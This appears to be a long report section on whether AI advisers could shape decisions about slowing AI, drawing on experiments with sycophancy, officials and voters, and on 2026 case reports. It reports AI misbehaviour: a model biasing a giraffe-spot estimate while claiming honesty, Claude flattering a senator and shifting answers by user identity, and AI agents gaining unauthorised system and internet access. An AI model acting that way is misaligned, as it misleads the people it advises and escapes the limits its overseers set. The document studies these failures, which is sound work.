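A model's loyalty to its developer could push its advice about a slowdown either way. AI companies earn money by selling better models, so a loyal model might play down the danger. But a model loyal to Anthropic might overrate Amodei's proposals for a slower pace. Researchers could test this cheaply by describing the 60 to 90 day waiting period to models from several companies and attaching Amodei's name in half of the prompts.

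A model's moral preferences can also bias its estimates. In one test by Betley and colleagues, a user asked how many spots there are on all the giraffes in the world and promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at about 54 million and lowered this to 36 million, while its summarised reasoning kept describing the estimate as honest. An AI adviser with a bias towards caution might skew its estimate in the same way when a minister asked how much time a limit on computing power would gain. Goldhaber warned against building advisers to promote a policy, but an adviser could develop this kind of bias without anyone intending it.

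### Flattery and the final decision

Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they appear to want to hear, is easy to find in transcripts, but its effect on decisions is harder to measure. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave about 1,500 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money between savings and shares or rating a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they decided, either straight away or after talking for up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or an extra-flattering one.

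The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. After these conversations, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected people to move further in the direction they already leaned. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical participant from the 50th to the 55th percentile.

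The final decisions were no worse on average, and those the researchers could check were slightly better. This is probably because useful information outweighed the harm from flattery. About 38% of the arguments the chatbot raised still went against the user's leaning, and some of those were new to the user. The extra-flattering chatbot was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument, and conversations with it did less to bring people closer together.

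Two other experiments are less reassuring. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize with a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

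| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot or no conversation | Opposite leanings moved closer together, and accuracy rose slightly |
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | Flattering or non-flattering chatbot | With flattery, people felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the conflict |
| Maier and colleagues | ChatGPT, human adviser or no adviser | Average donations of £25.80, £28.30 and £30.40, with no significant difference |

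The first two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues did not include a group that used no AI, so they cannot tell whether the flattered participants were worse off than if they had talked to nobody. Both experiments suggest that less flattery would be better.

The two studies disagree about whether people like flattery. Cheng's participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and rated its answers higher, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-flattering one less useful and less enjoyable, perhaps because people want comfort about a quarrel with a friend but a straight answer about an investment. A minister with a promise to defend is probably more like the person with the quarrel. He favors one answer much more strongly than someone who read about a savings problem two minutes ago, so the reassuring average from the 30 tasks may not apply to him.

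In the donation experiment, people rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, and it affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. Yet it did not detectably change how much they gave. With about 150 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. But AI systems instructed to persuade did raise donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so the lack of an effect here may be partly because the chatbot was told only to advise.

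Maier and colleagues also put the donation decision to the model directly, and it gave the whole £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. When it suggested an amount to a participant in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. The model's answer to a bare question was a poor guide to its advice once a person had said what they wanted to do. Opper's votes and Kauk's 10% are also answers to bare questions, so they may have the same problem. A voter who opens by saying that AI frightens her may get quite different advice from one who says the fears are overblown.

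Advice can also shift with a user's politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites an experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models showed less liberal bias when the prompt identified the user as a conservative. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that give only a user's political identity with prompts that add an opinion. A model that responds to identity alone is inferring an opinion the user hasn't stated. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think AI is developing too fast, and advice that followed party would reinforce that gap. It would also undermine the cascade Goldhaber hopes for, which depends on people expecting their neighbours to get much the same advice as they do.

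### Competence on questions with answers

An unbiased adviser can still be a poor forecaster or strategist, and these studies only partly test competence. The average overestimate for ordinary salaries was only 3.5%, but large errors in both directions could cancel in an average. After talking to the chatbot, people did only slightly better on Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with correct answers, which included forecasting a company's earnings and updating a probability after new evidence. Estimates of the risk from superintelligence can't yet be checked against correct answers.

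One of Kauk's results suggests that models do not derive their estimates of that risk by reasoning. He had them answer with different amounts of reasoning, from none to the maximum available. More reasoning raised the upper end of their stated range but barely changed their best estimate. If a model reached 10% by weighing the evidence, one might expect more reasoning to change that estimate at least sometimes.

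Strategic judgement matters most on the leader route, where bad advice could start a confrontation. In earlier research, models tended to escalate crises in national-security scenarios. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical steps by the user substantially reduced this risk. The quality of the advice therefore depends on whether somebody in the minister's office knows to take them. Conlon and Schwardmann's study included strategic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The chatbot drew people with opposite leanings together about as much in strategic tasks as in others, but this does not necessarily mean that they played well.

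### A flattered minister and a misled public

Flattery is mainly a danger when AI tools are used to advise leaders. The European science minister can guard against it fairly easily, though a leader who wants to hear that he is right will not bother. The minister's staff can ask the same question twice, once as if he favoured the limit on computing power and once as if he opposed it, and give him both sets of arguments.

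Flattery would cancel out among millions of voters only if their leanings were evenly balanced. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. If flattery moved each of these people one point further in the direction they already leaned, average opinion would move 0.56 points towards caution (0.64 − 0.08). If ordinary chatbots draw people towards the middle, as they did in the 30 tasks, the majority for caution might weaken instead. Neither change would be evidence that the public understood the risk better.

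A developer's interest could affect both routes, since a government may buy its AI adviser from one company and most voters use one of a few assistants. Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers use models from more than one company for political topics. Doing the same should help ministers and voters guard against a model's bias toward its developer. It would do little about the tendency to overrate AI, which all 11 models in the salary and credential experiments shared, or about an estimate of 10% that nearly every developer's models give.

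Shared errors do the most damage on the public route. If a million voters each independently misjudged the risk by about 20 points, their average would typically be off by only 0.02 points (20/√1,000,000). If they all took their estimate from models that were 5 points too low, the average would be off by 5 points no matter how many people asked.

Leaders can share an error too. In Opper's poll, the models produced the argument that a pause would fail because rivals would carry on. In the earlier stag hunt, each country does best to match its rival. If two governments there believed this argument, both would race, and each would see the other's racing as confirmation that its adviser was right.

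## Field experiments with officials: whether evidence and public opinion move them

Even sound advice affects policy only if an official acts on it. Economists and political scientists have tested whether mayors, state legislators and city departments act on information they receive. Some researchers gave officials research findings, and others told them what their constituents wanted. The latter matters for the public route because voters can hardly sway a legislator who misjudges what they want. The researchers used meetings, reports, phone calls and a website, not AI, and none of the experiments concerned the pace of AI development.

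### Mayors and a reminder letter

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). Brazilian mayors are a reasonable stand-in for national leaders because they are directly elected and have a lot of personal power over local policy.

In the first experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to see the result of a real trial. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimate about a third of the way towards it. On average they did not favour results that confirmed what they already believed. About a quarter did not change their estimate, although some may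 have changed their minds by less than the smallest step they could enter.

An update of that size may not be enough to change a leader's decision. In the earlier invented calculation, a leader who faced a political cost of 5 held back only if he put the chance of disaster above 10%. Suppose he starts at 5% and his adviser says 15%. If he moved a third of the way toward the adviser's estimate, as the Brazilian officials did, he would end up at just over 8% and would still race.

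The officials also gave too little extra weight to larger studies. A trial in Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica. If the trials differed in reliability only because of sample size, then under the standard rules of probability, the weight officials put on the trial relative to their earlier beliefs should have been about 11 times as large for the Colombian trial as for the Jamaican one. It was only 1.8 times as large. An AI adviser that explained how much weight each study deserved could help with this mistake.

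The second experiment tested whether research changed policy. At a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor presented trials of such letters, which had a main estimate of a 12% improvement, and the mayors took home a printed summary. Of those invited, 38% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

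In the group that received no invitation, 32% of municipalities did. Attending the session raised this by about 10 percentage points, but the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval: roughly zero to 21 points) and applies only to mayors who came because of the invitation. Averaged over everyone invited, the effect was about 4 points (0.38 × 10.3).

The session may have worked because mayors learned that the letters were effective, or only that such letters existed. It may also have made them think more about tax collection in general, though they did not make more use of another common policy, financial incentives for paying on time. Hjort and colleagues accept that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well. This matters for AI advice because, if the mayors were following a source they trusted and paying little attention to its evidence, a trusted adviser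 that was wrong could have influenced them just as much.

### Cities that tested a policy and then ignored the result

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to government communications, such as a reworded letter. The cities had evidence from their own trials, but when the researchers later went back to the 67 city departments that had run them, the tested change had been adopted in 27% of cases, or about 20 of the 73.

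The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which changes cities adopted. Collins (2024) notes in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted the new version 25% of the time even when it had done worse than the old one in the trial.

Cities were more likely to keep a change to a message they already sent than to start sending a new one, and this difference was the best predictor of adoption. DellaVigna and colleagues think organisational inertia explains this better than the cost of a new mailing, because they found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. When staff reuse last year's letter, the tested change stays in it. The researchers also asked experts and practitioners to predict the results, and both groups overestimated how much the evidence would matter.

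The researchers had only about 20 adoptions to study, so they could have missed a modest effect of strong evidence. They also couldn't randomly assign strong results to some cities and weak results to others.

The findings from Brazil and the United States are compatible. Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who had heard about a policy with mayors who mostly had not, whereas every American department already knew about the change it had tested. Hearing about an idea from a credible source may lead officials to try it, even if they make little distinction between ideas that worked and those that did not. If so, an AI adviser might influence the European science minister more by mentioning an option he had overlooked than by giving him a better estimate of how well it would work.

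Inertia would also make some forms of restraint easier to adopt than others. Anthropic's leaders, for example, could lengthen their 14-day waiting period by changing a rule they already have, whereas an international inspectorate for computing power would have no existing routine to build on.

### What politicians think their voters want

On the public route, officials also need to know what the public wants. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) tests whether they do. In October 2014, 1,803 candidates for American state legislatures, 685 of whom already held office, estimated what percentage of people in their district agreed with various policies. Broockman and Skovron compared these estimates with a survey of 56,200 members of the public that used almost identical wording.

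| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always allowed as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for working immigrants without papers | 46% | 37% |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% |
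| Police questioning of anyone they suspect is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

On all seven issues, politicians thought their districts were more conservative than the districts actually were. Both parties made this error, but Republicans' errors were larger. Even in districts where most people supported same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average thought their constituents opposed it by three to one. About one in five of the candidates contacted took part, and their districts were similar to those of the candidates who did not.

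Politicians in more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates of their constituents' views, so they noticed differences between districts, but their estimates were too conservative nearly everywhere. Broockman and Skovron suspect the error comes from which citizens contact politicians. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of Congress's office, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. The researchers did not vary contact experimentally, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

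The gun question is the most relevant to AI. More than four in five people agreed on a heavily debated policy, yet the average politician thought opinion was evenly split. Legislators could be just as unaware of the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. But the direction of the error might differ. Legislators will underestimate support for a slowdown if the people who contact them about AI are mostly executives who want fewer rules, and may overestimate it if most are residents fighting a data centre. Broockman and Skovron acknowledge that such errors could change in size or even direction, for instance in response to protests.

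Officials and advisers who never face voters can also misjudge public opinion. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, summarises research by Alexander Furnas in which government officials, lobbyists and media figures all overestimated how much the public agreed with them. An aide who wants faster AI development could therefore tell a minister in good faith that the country wants it too.

### Telling them what voters want

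Showing politicians a poll might correct their misjudgments of voters. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested this in New Mexico in 2008. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals, which the legislature was about to consider in a special summer session, and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote with their constituents than those who weren't sent the results.

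Butler and Nickerson's estimate may be too low. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the experiment and found evidence that legislators had influenced one another. Suppose the reports made the legislators who received them 20 percentage points more likely to vote with their constituents, and news of the reports made the others 10 points more likely to do so. Comparing the two groups would show an effect of only 10 points, although the reports had affected both. Coppock estimated that the total effect in New Mexico was about twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported.

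*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes a randomised experiment in which legislators who received at least one call from a constituent asking them to support a bill were 11–12% more likely to support it. The effect did not depend on the legislator's party or on how competitive the district was.

Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, had much less success. They built an online dashboard of constituents' opinions and invited 2,346 state legislators to look at it. In their first study, 11% did so, despite three rounds of emails and a round of phone calls, and in the second, 2.3% did. The legislators who looked were no better at estimating what their constituents thought.

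The finding about accuracy is weaker than the finding about attention. In the first study, about 260 legislators opened the dashboard, and only about a fifth of them answered the follow-up survey. With so few answers, the researchers could reliably detect an improvement only if it cut the average error by at least about 40%.

| Experiment | How the information arrived | Decision at hand | Result |
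|---|---|---|---|
| Hjort and colleagues | A 45-minute session and a printed summary | Policy for a new term of office | About 10 points more adoption among those who attended |
| Butler and Nickerson | A report on the legislator's own district | Votes in a special session | Legislators much more likely to vote with constituents |
| Bergan | Phone calls from constituents | A particular bill | 11–12% more likely to support it |
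| Kalla and Porter | An invitation to log in to a website | None in particular | 11% and 2.3% looked, with no detectable gain in accuracy |

The difference probably has several causes. A legislator about to vote on a spending proposal can use a poll about it right away, but she can easily put off reading figures on four policies, most of which may never come before her. The New Mexico report also went straight to legislators, whereas those in Kalla and Porter's study had to log in to a website. Finally, the New Mexico vote was on a minor budget question, while the website covered abortion, gun sales and the minimum wage. Most politicians settled their positions on those issues long ago, so they may have less use for a poll on them, or may discount results that contradict their views.

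These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differed in many ways, including what they measured. Butler and Nickerson recorded votes, while Kalla and Porter asked legislators what they believed. A researcher could test timing alone by sending the same district poll to some legislators a week before a vote and to others six months before.

Correcting a false belief does not always change what a politician wants, either. The Niskanen Center also describes work by Adam Thal, who found that politicians overestimated their constituents' financial struggles. When he corrected them, their opinions stayed the same.

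The website is the most worrying precedent for AI tools, because an AI adviser is also useful only if someone consults it, and Goldhaber's scenarios depend on leaders doing so. The public route has an advantage here, because a constituent who phones gets some of the legislator's attention even if the legislator isn't looking for information. An AI assistant could help people contact a politician for the first time, which might also correct the bias that comes from politicians hearing mostly from one side. But if offices find that assistants write most of their mail, they may start to ignore it, much as better writing stopped being a sign that a petition would succeed once a petition site offered an AI writing tool.

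### How far a reminder letter is from a slowdown

Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they were cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial. A small change in a mayor's beliefs can be enough to change a policy that faces few obstacles. Slowing AI, by contrast, could mean giving up growth, medical progress and perhaps a lead over China. A leader who fully accepted an adviser's warning might still decide that the losses were too great.

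A mayor's letters also work whether or not the next town sends them, but in the stag hunt described earlier, a country that holds back while its rival races gets the worst outcome. Its leader therefore has to judge what the rival will do as well as how dangerous AI is. Officials in the Brazilian experiments did not have to judge what other towns would do.

Mistakes are easier to correct in local government, too. If reminder letters bring in no money, the mayor can see this in the accounts and stop sending them. A country can end a slowdown whenever it likes but may not recover the lead it lost, and if it races and the result is a disaster, it may not get a second chance. Either way, the leader would learn too late whether the advice was good. American cities often failed to act on quick feedback from their own trials, so there is little reason to expect national leaders to use evidence better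 without it.

Many mayors could introduce the letters largely on their own authority. The European science minister has to persuade his cabinet, and an American president who wants binding limits generally needs Congress. Unlike the officials in these experiments, the leaders of AI companies answer to investors and can lose staff and customers to a competitor, so an effect found among mayors might not carry over to them at all.

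In some respects, though, the experiments may understate what AI advice could do. A national leader would presumably give more time to a possible catastrophe than a mayor gives to tax reminders. The instructor in Brazil gave one short talk, and the organisers avoided confidently answering questions that went beyond it, such as whether text messages would work as well as letters. An AI adviser can answer such questions for as long as the official wants, including in later conversations.

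### A test with a real vote at the end

A direct test of the leader route would give AI advice to officials who have a real decision to make about AI. State legislators are the most practical choice, because there are thousands of them and they vote on bills. Suppose several legislatures were due to consider bills that would require a waiting period before a developer could use a new model in its own research. A few weeks before the votes, researchers could assign legislators' offices at random to four groups:

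| | No poll | Poll of the legislator's own district |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser discusses an unrelated bill | Neither advice nor public pressure | Public pressure only |
| AI adviser discusses the AI bill | Advice only | Advice and public pressure |

The fourth group matters because some legislators, like the leader in the earlier calculation, may change course only when they receive both advice and political pressure. A fifth group could receive the adviser's main points as a printed briefing, which would show whether the conversation itself added anything.

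The researchers would tell the adviser to answer accurately, without arguing for or against the bill. To check for flattery, they would record each legislator's leaning beforehand and see whether the advice matched it. They should also visit the offices in person. Suppose half of the legislators would support the bill without advice and 60% would support it with advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, they would need about 380 offices in each of the two groups compared. If only 38% of the invited legislators took part, as in Brazil, the difference between the groups would shrink to about 4 points and they would need about 2,700 offices in each. Testing whether advice and pressure reinforce each other would take even more offices.

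Legislators talk to one another, so the New Mexico problem would recur. One solution is to assign whole legislatures or committees to receive advice, although this leaves fewer independent units to compare. Another is to advise a larger share of offices in some legislatures than in others, then check whether legislators who received no advice vote differently when more of their colleagues received it.

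The study should measure whether legislators' choices fit their own aims rather than whether they became more cautious, since good advice might reasonably make some of them less cautious. Lifland estimates that a 60–90 day waiting period gains about two months of delay and that a six-week pause in pretraining gains only days. Before the conversation, legislators could say how much delay they wanted, if any. Afterwards, someone who wanted two months should prefer the waiting period to the pause, and someone who wanted no delay should reject both. The adviser would have to explain how uncertain those estimates are, and the researchers could check whether legislators had understood the uncertainty.

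The researchers would then compare votes, amendments and public statements over the following year. They would also ask what each legislator believed about the risk, other countries and opinion in the district. If beliefs changed but votes did not, either the legislators' incentives held them back or the advice failed to change what they wanted. Legislators who changed their votes without a change in understanding may have deferred to the AI, which would be a poor reason to trust the outcome.

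State legislators do not negotiate with China, so testing whether AI advice helps rival governments cooperate would need a separate exercise. Pairs of former diplomats and defence officials could play two governments deciding whether to limit AI development. Every player would consult an AI adviser, and in half of the pairs each player would also know that the other had received the same advice. Some of these pairs could also inspect each other's computing power. If the pairs who knew they shared advice agreed to limits more often, that would support Goldhaber's hope that shared advice makes cooperation easier. If they did so only when they could also inspect each other's computing power, verification would look like the more important part of his scenario. People take greater risks in a game than in office, so the exercise could show which conditions help, but not how a real government would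 choose.

Presidents and the heads of frontier AI companies are too few and too different from one another to study in a randomised trial. Evidence about them will have to come mostly from individual cases where someone can trace what advice a leader received and what happened next.

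## Case reports: advice that reached leaders in 2025 and 2026

The best-known conversation between a senior politician and an AI system about slowing AI down is Senator Bernie Sanders's interview with Anthropic's Claude. IBTimes UK reports that the Vermont senator published a nine-minute video on 19 March 2026 in which he questioned Claude about privacy, political advertising and data centres. The video had passed two million views by the time the journalist Mike Masnick criticised it in Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets*.

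### A senator asks twice

Sanders asked Claude whether there should be a moratorium on AI data centres. Claude answered that a moratorium would buy time to put safeguards in place, but that a more targeted approach "might be stronger". It suggested requiring explicit consent for data collection, limiting what data companies may use for training, and letting people see and delete their own information. Claude was mildly opposing the moratorium, but it also confused two proposals. It compared its suggested rules with a pause in all AI development, although Sanders had asked only about data centres.

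Sanders replied that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on politics to prevent those safeguards, and asked whether a moratorium therefore made sense. Claude answered, "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality," and called a moratorium on new data centres a pragmatic response.

Masnick calls this sycophancy, and he is probably right. But Sanders had given a reason, and a good adviser should change its answer when it hears a good reason. Sanders's reason had some basis. IBTimes UK reports that in August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a $100 million political fund to oppose strict AI regulation, and that Meta set up another.

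But companies that can block privacy rules in Congress can presumably also block a moratorium, and they would have more reason to, because it would stop them from building. Sanders's objection applied to his own proposal at least as much as to Claude's. A useful adviser would have told him so, but Claude dropped its proposal and adopted his without asking whether it was any more likely to pass.

Masnick then interviewed Claude, after telling it that he was writing an article about how silly such interviews are. Claude agreed with him too, and attributed the alarming answers in the video to Sanders's leading questions. Masnick considers both interviews worthless as evidence. He also points out that viewers can't tell whether Sanders's staff had prepared Claude before filming.

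The answers also seem to depend on who is asking. Gizmodo reports that Claude readily acknowledges the collection of huge amounts of personal data when a user claims to be Sanders and asks about privacy, but plays it down when the user claims to be Donald Trump. The example is one person's demonstration, posted on X the day after the video. It concerned privacy, not a moratorium, and the same model's answers can differ by chance. Still, it fits the experiments in which models adapted to a user's politics. If it is typical, two politicians who each consulted Claude before negotiating an AI law could begin negotiations disagreeing more than they would have without it.

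There is no sign that Claude influenced Senator Bernie Sanders. In a statement of 23 February, his office noted that he had proposed a moratorium "a few months ago". Before the video he had also questioned several AI researchers in person, including Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Six days after the video, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium bill. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), cites scientists and company heads who have supported a pause, but doesn't mention Claude.

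Sanders's video presented Claude's statements to the public as evidence, so it is closer to the public route than to the leader route. Viewers had little reason to be persuaded. If Claude would have agreed with anyone who pushed, its agreement was no more informative than a warning from an adviser trained to always warn.

### What other leaders have asked

In August 2025 Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French assistant Le Chat for a second opinion. He said he asked them what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. The second question is a sensible precaution against flattery, because it asks for the case against his own position. The Swedish AI researcher Virginia Dignum objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT.

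Peter Kyle's use of ChatGPT as Britain's technology secretary is better documented, because the magazine *New Scientist* obtained his records in March 2025 under freedom of information law. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. He was mostly looking things up. The question about small businesses comes closest to policy advice, and its premise is that faster adoption is desirable.

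Governments have also built AI into official work. In January 2025 Kyle's department announced Humphrey, a set of tools for British civil servants, one of which could summarise policy papers and help prepare briefings. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho describe USAi.gov, through which American agencies use models from several companies. They also report that defence and national security agencies have used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. A minister may therefore receive advice partly written by AI without personally using a chatbot.

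Harris and Cho also describe how a government can drop an AI system over a dispute with its developer. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company asked to exclude two military uses of Claude, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. USAi.gov dropped Claude, then restored it after a judge blocked the order in March. In September an appeals court upheld a separate measure that lets the Defense Department keep Anthropic's products out of its systems. The dispute was about Claude's permitted uses, not its advice, but a leader who disliked an AI adviser's warnings could replace it in much the same way.

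None of these cases shows AI advice leading anyone to restrain AI development. Kristersson gave no example of a decision that the advice changed, Kyle's published questions were not about the pace of AI, and Sanders already wanted a moratorium before he consulted an AI.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that AI advice has had no effect. Leaders have reasons to keep quiet about consulting a chatbot, as the reaction to Kristersson suggests, and Kyle's questions became public only because a journalist requested them. A convincing case would need a record of what the leader thought beforehand, a record of the conversation, and a later decision that other events did not explain equally well. Freedom of information requests could supply the two records for ministers in some countries, but they do not cover the heads of AI companies.

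### Briefings and open letters

Human experts have been warning leaders about AI for longer, so their record gives some idea of what AI advisers might achieve. The campaign group ControlAI has done this systematically in Britain. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), by one of its staff, describes meetings with members of both houses of Parliament and of the devolved legislatures, and reports that very few of them were up to date on AI. ControlAI told them that leading scientists and company heads consider extinction a real risk, and asked them to support a public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported it.

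That is a better response than most of the researchers in the field experiments got from politicians. But parliamentarians who accept a meeting about extinction may already be worried, and signing a statement does not oblige them to vote against their party. Labour had also promised the kind of binding regulation the statement called for in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour member could have signed out of loyalty to the manifesto. ControlAI could measure how much its briefings add by inviting a random half of the remaining members first, then comparing the two halves' signing rates before inviting the rest.

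In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, briefed members of Congress in a closed session. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has since warned publicly that AI could escape human control. Two months after the briefing, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Its more than two dozen members plan to help write AI bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

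The dates alone are not enough to credit Hinton with this. Between the briefing and the caucus, voters elected a new Congress, and in September Amodei asked for a slower pace. A member could have joined without hearing Hinton. Comparing the members who attended with those who wanted to but had a scheduling conflict would be more informative, though the sample would be tiny.

The employees' open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the similar title suggests that the employees' wording, at least, had reached him. It is less clear that their argument changed his mind, since he credits events. Employees have leverage over company heads that outside experts lack, because a company that loses its researchers falls behind. So if the letter did influence Amodei, it may have done so through pressure rather than advice.

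In an earlier letter, from 2023, more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders called for a pause of at least six months in the most advanced AI work, but the leading companies carried on. Elon Musk signed the letter but founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. Sanders's office cites a remark Musk made in December that, given the choice, he would slow both AI and robotics. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that he would back a pause if he knew that rival companies and other countries were stopping as well, and Amodei said something similar in February.

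If these statements are sincere, Hassabis and Amodei have the preferences of the players in the stag hunt, who would rather hold back as long as the others do. A better briefing on the danger, whether from a person or an AI system, would then add little. They would need a way to know that their rivals had stopped. They may also find it easy to promise a pause on a condition they don't expect anyone to meet.

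### A warning that the White House acted on

In the clearest case of a warning followed by government action, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, warned about one of his company's own models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided against a general release. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's science and technology council, later said that Amodei came to Washington "and basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the remark, along with Sacks's complaint that Anthropic was to blame for the government scrutiny that followed.

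The Trump administration came into office opposed to Joe Biden's AI policies, but by early May it was about to adopt many of them, according to *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). Later that month, Trump postponed a ceremony for an executive order on oversight because he had concerns about the order. Less than two weeks later he signed an order, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). It set up a voluntary framework under which the government can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release.

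Anyone who doubted Amodei's warning could check it within days, because Anthropic's partners were using the model and could see what it found. Warnings about superintelligence can't be checked this way. The action that followed only delayed the release of finished models for the sake of cybersecurity, and companies remained free to build the next ones as fast as they liked. Officials might also have acted without Amodei's visit, though later, since they could see the model's abilities for themselves.

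### From a voluntary order to an approved list of customers

The administration soon went further than its own order. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the last of the restrictions on 30 June.

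In late June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers that the administration had approved. The administration had only asked for this, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products for two weeks. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. In July CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use new frontier models, citing two people familiar with the matter. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

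It is hard to settle who is right because the White House did not publish the testing framework it finalised in August (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers.

This is probably the most important development of the year for the leader route. A president who became convinced that AI was moving too fast might not have to wait for Congress, since officials have already delayed releases with export controls and informal requests. But this power depends on one person's judgement, and he can stop using it if he changes his mind, or use it to punish a company he dislikes. In August a federal judge ruled that some of the administration's earlier actions against Anthropic had violated the company's constitutional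 rights.

### Pauses and promises

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access that it was not meant to have. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted 11 days at most. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release that month.

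AI's role in OpenAI's training pause was to help end it. Before restarting training, the company had teams of AI agents attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found. In a separate review, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

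Amodei and Altman both cited their companies' voluntary pauses when they asked for stricter rules on 30 November (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). The pauses show that a company can stop briefly and survive. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop for long, because OpenAI restarted within days and Anthropic is delaying its next pretraining run by about six weeks.

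On 29 September Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four parts:

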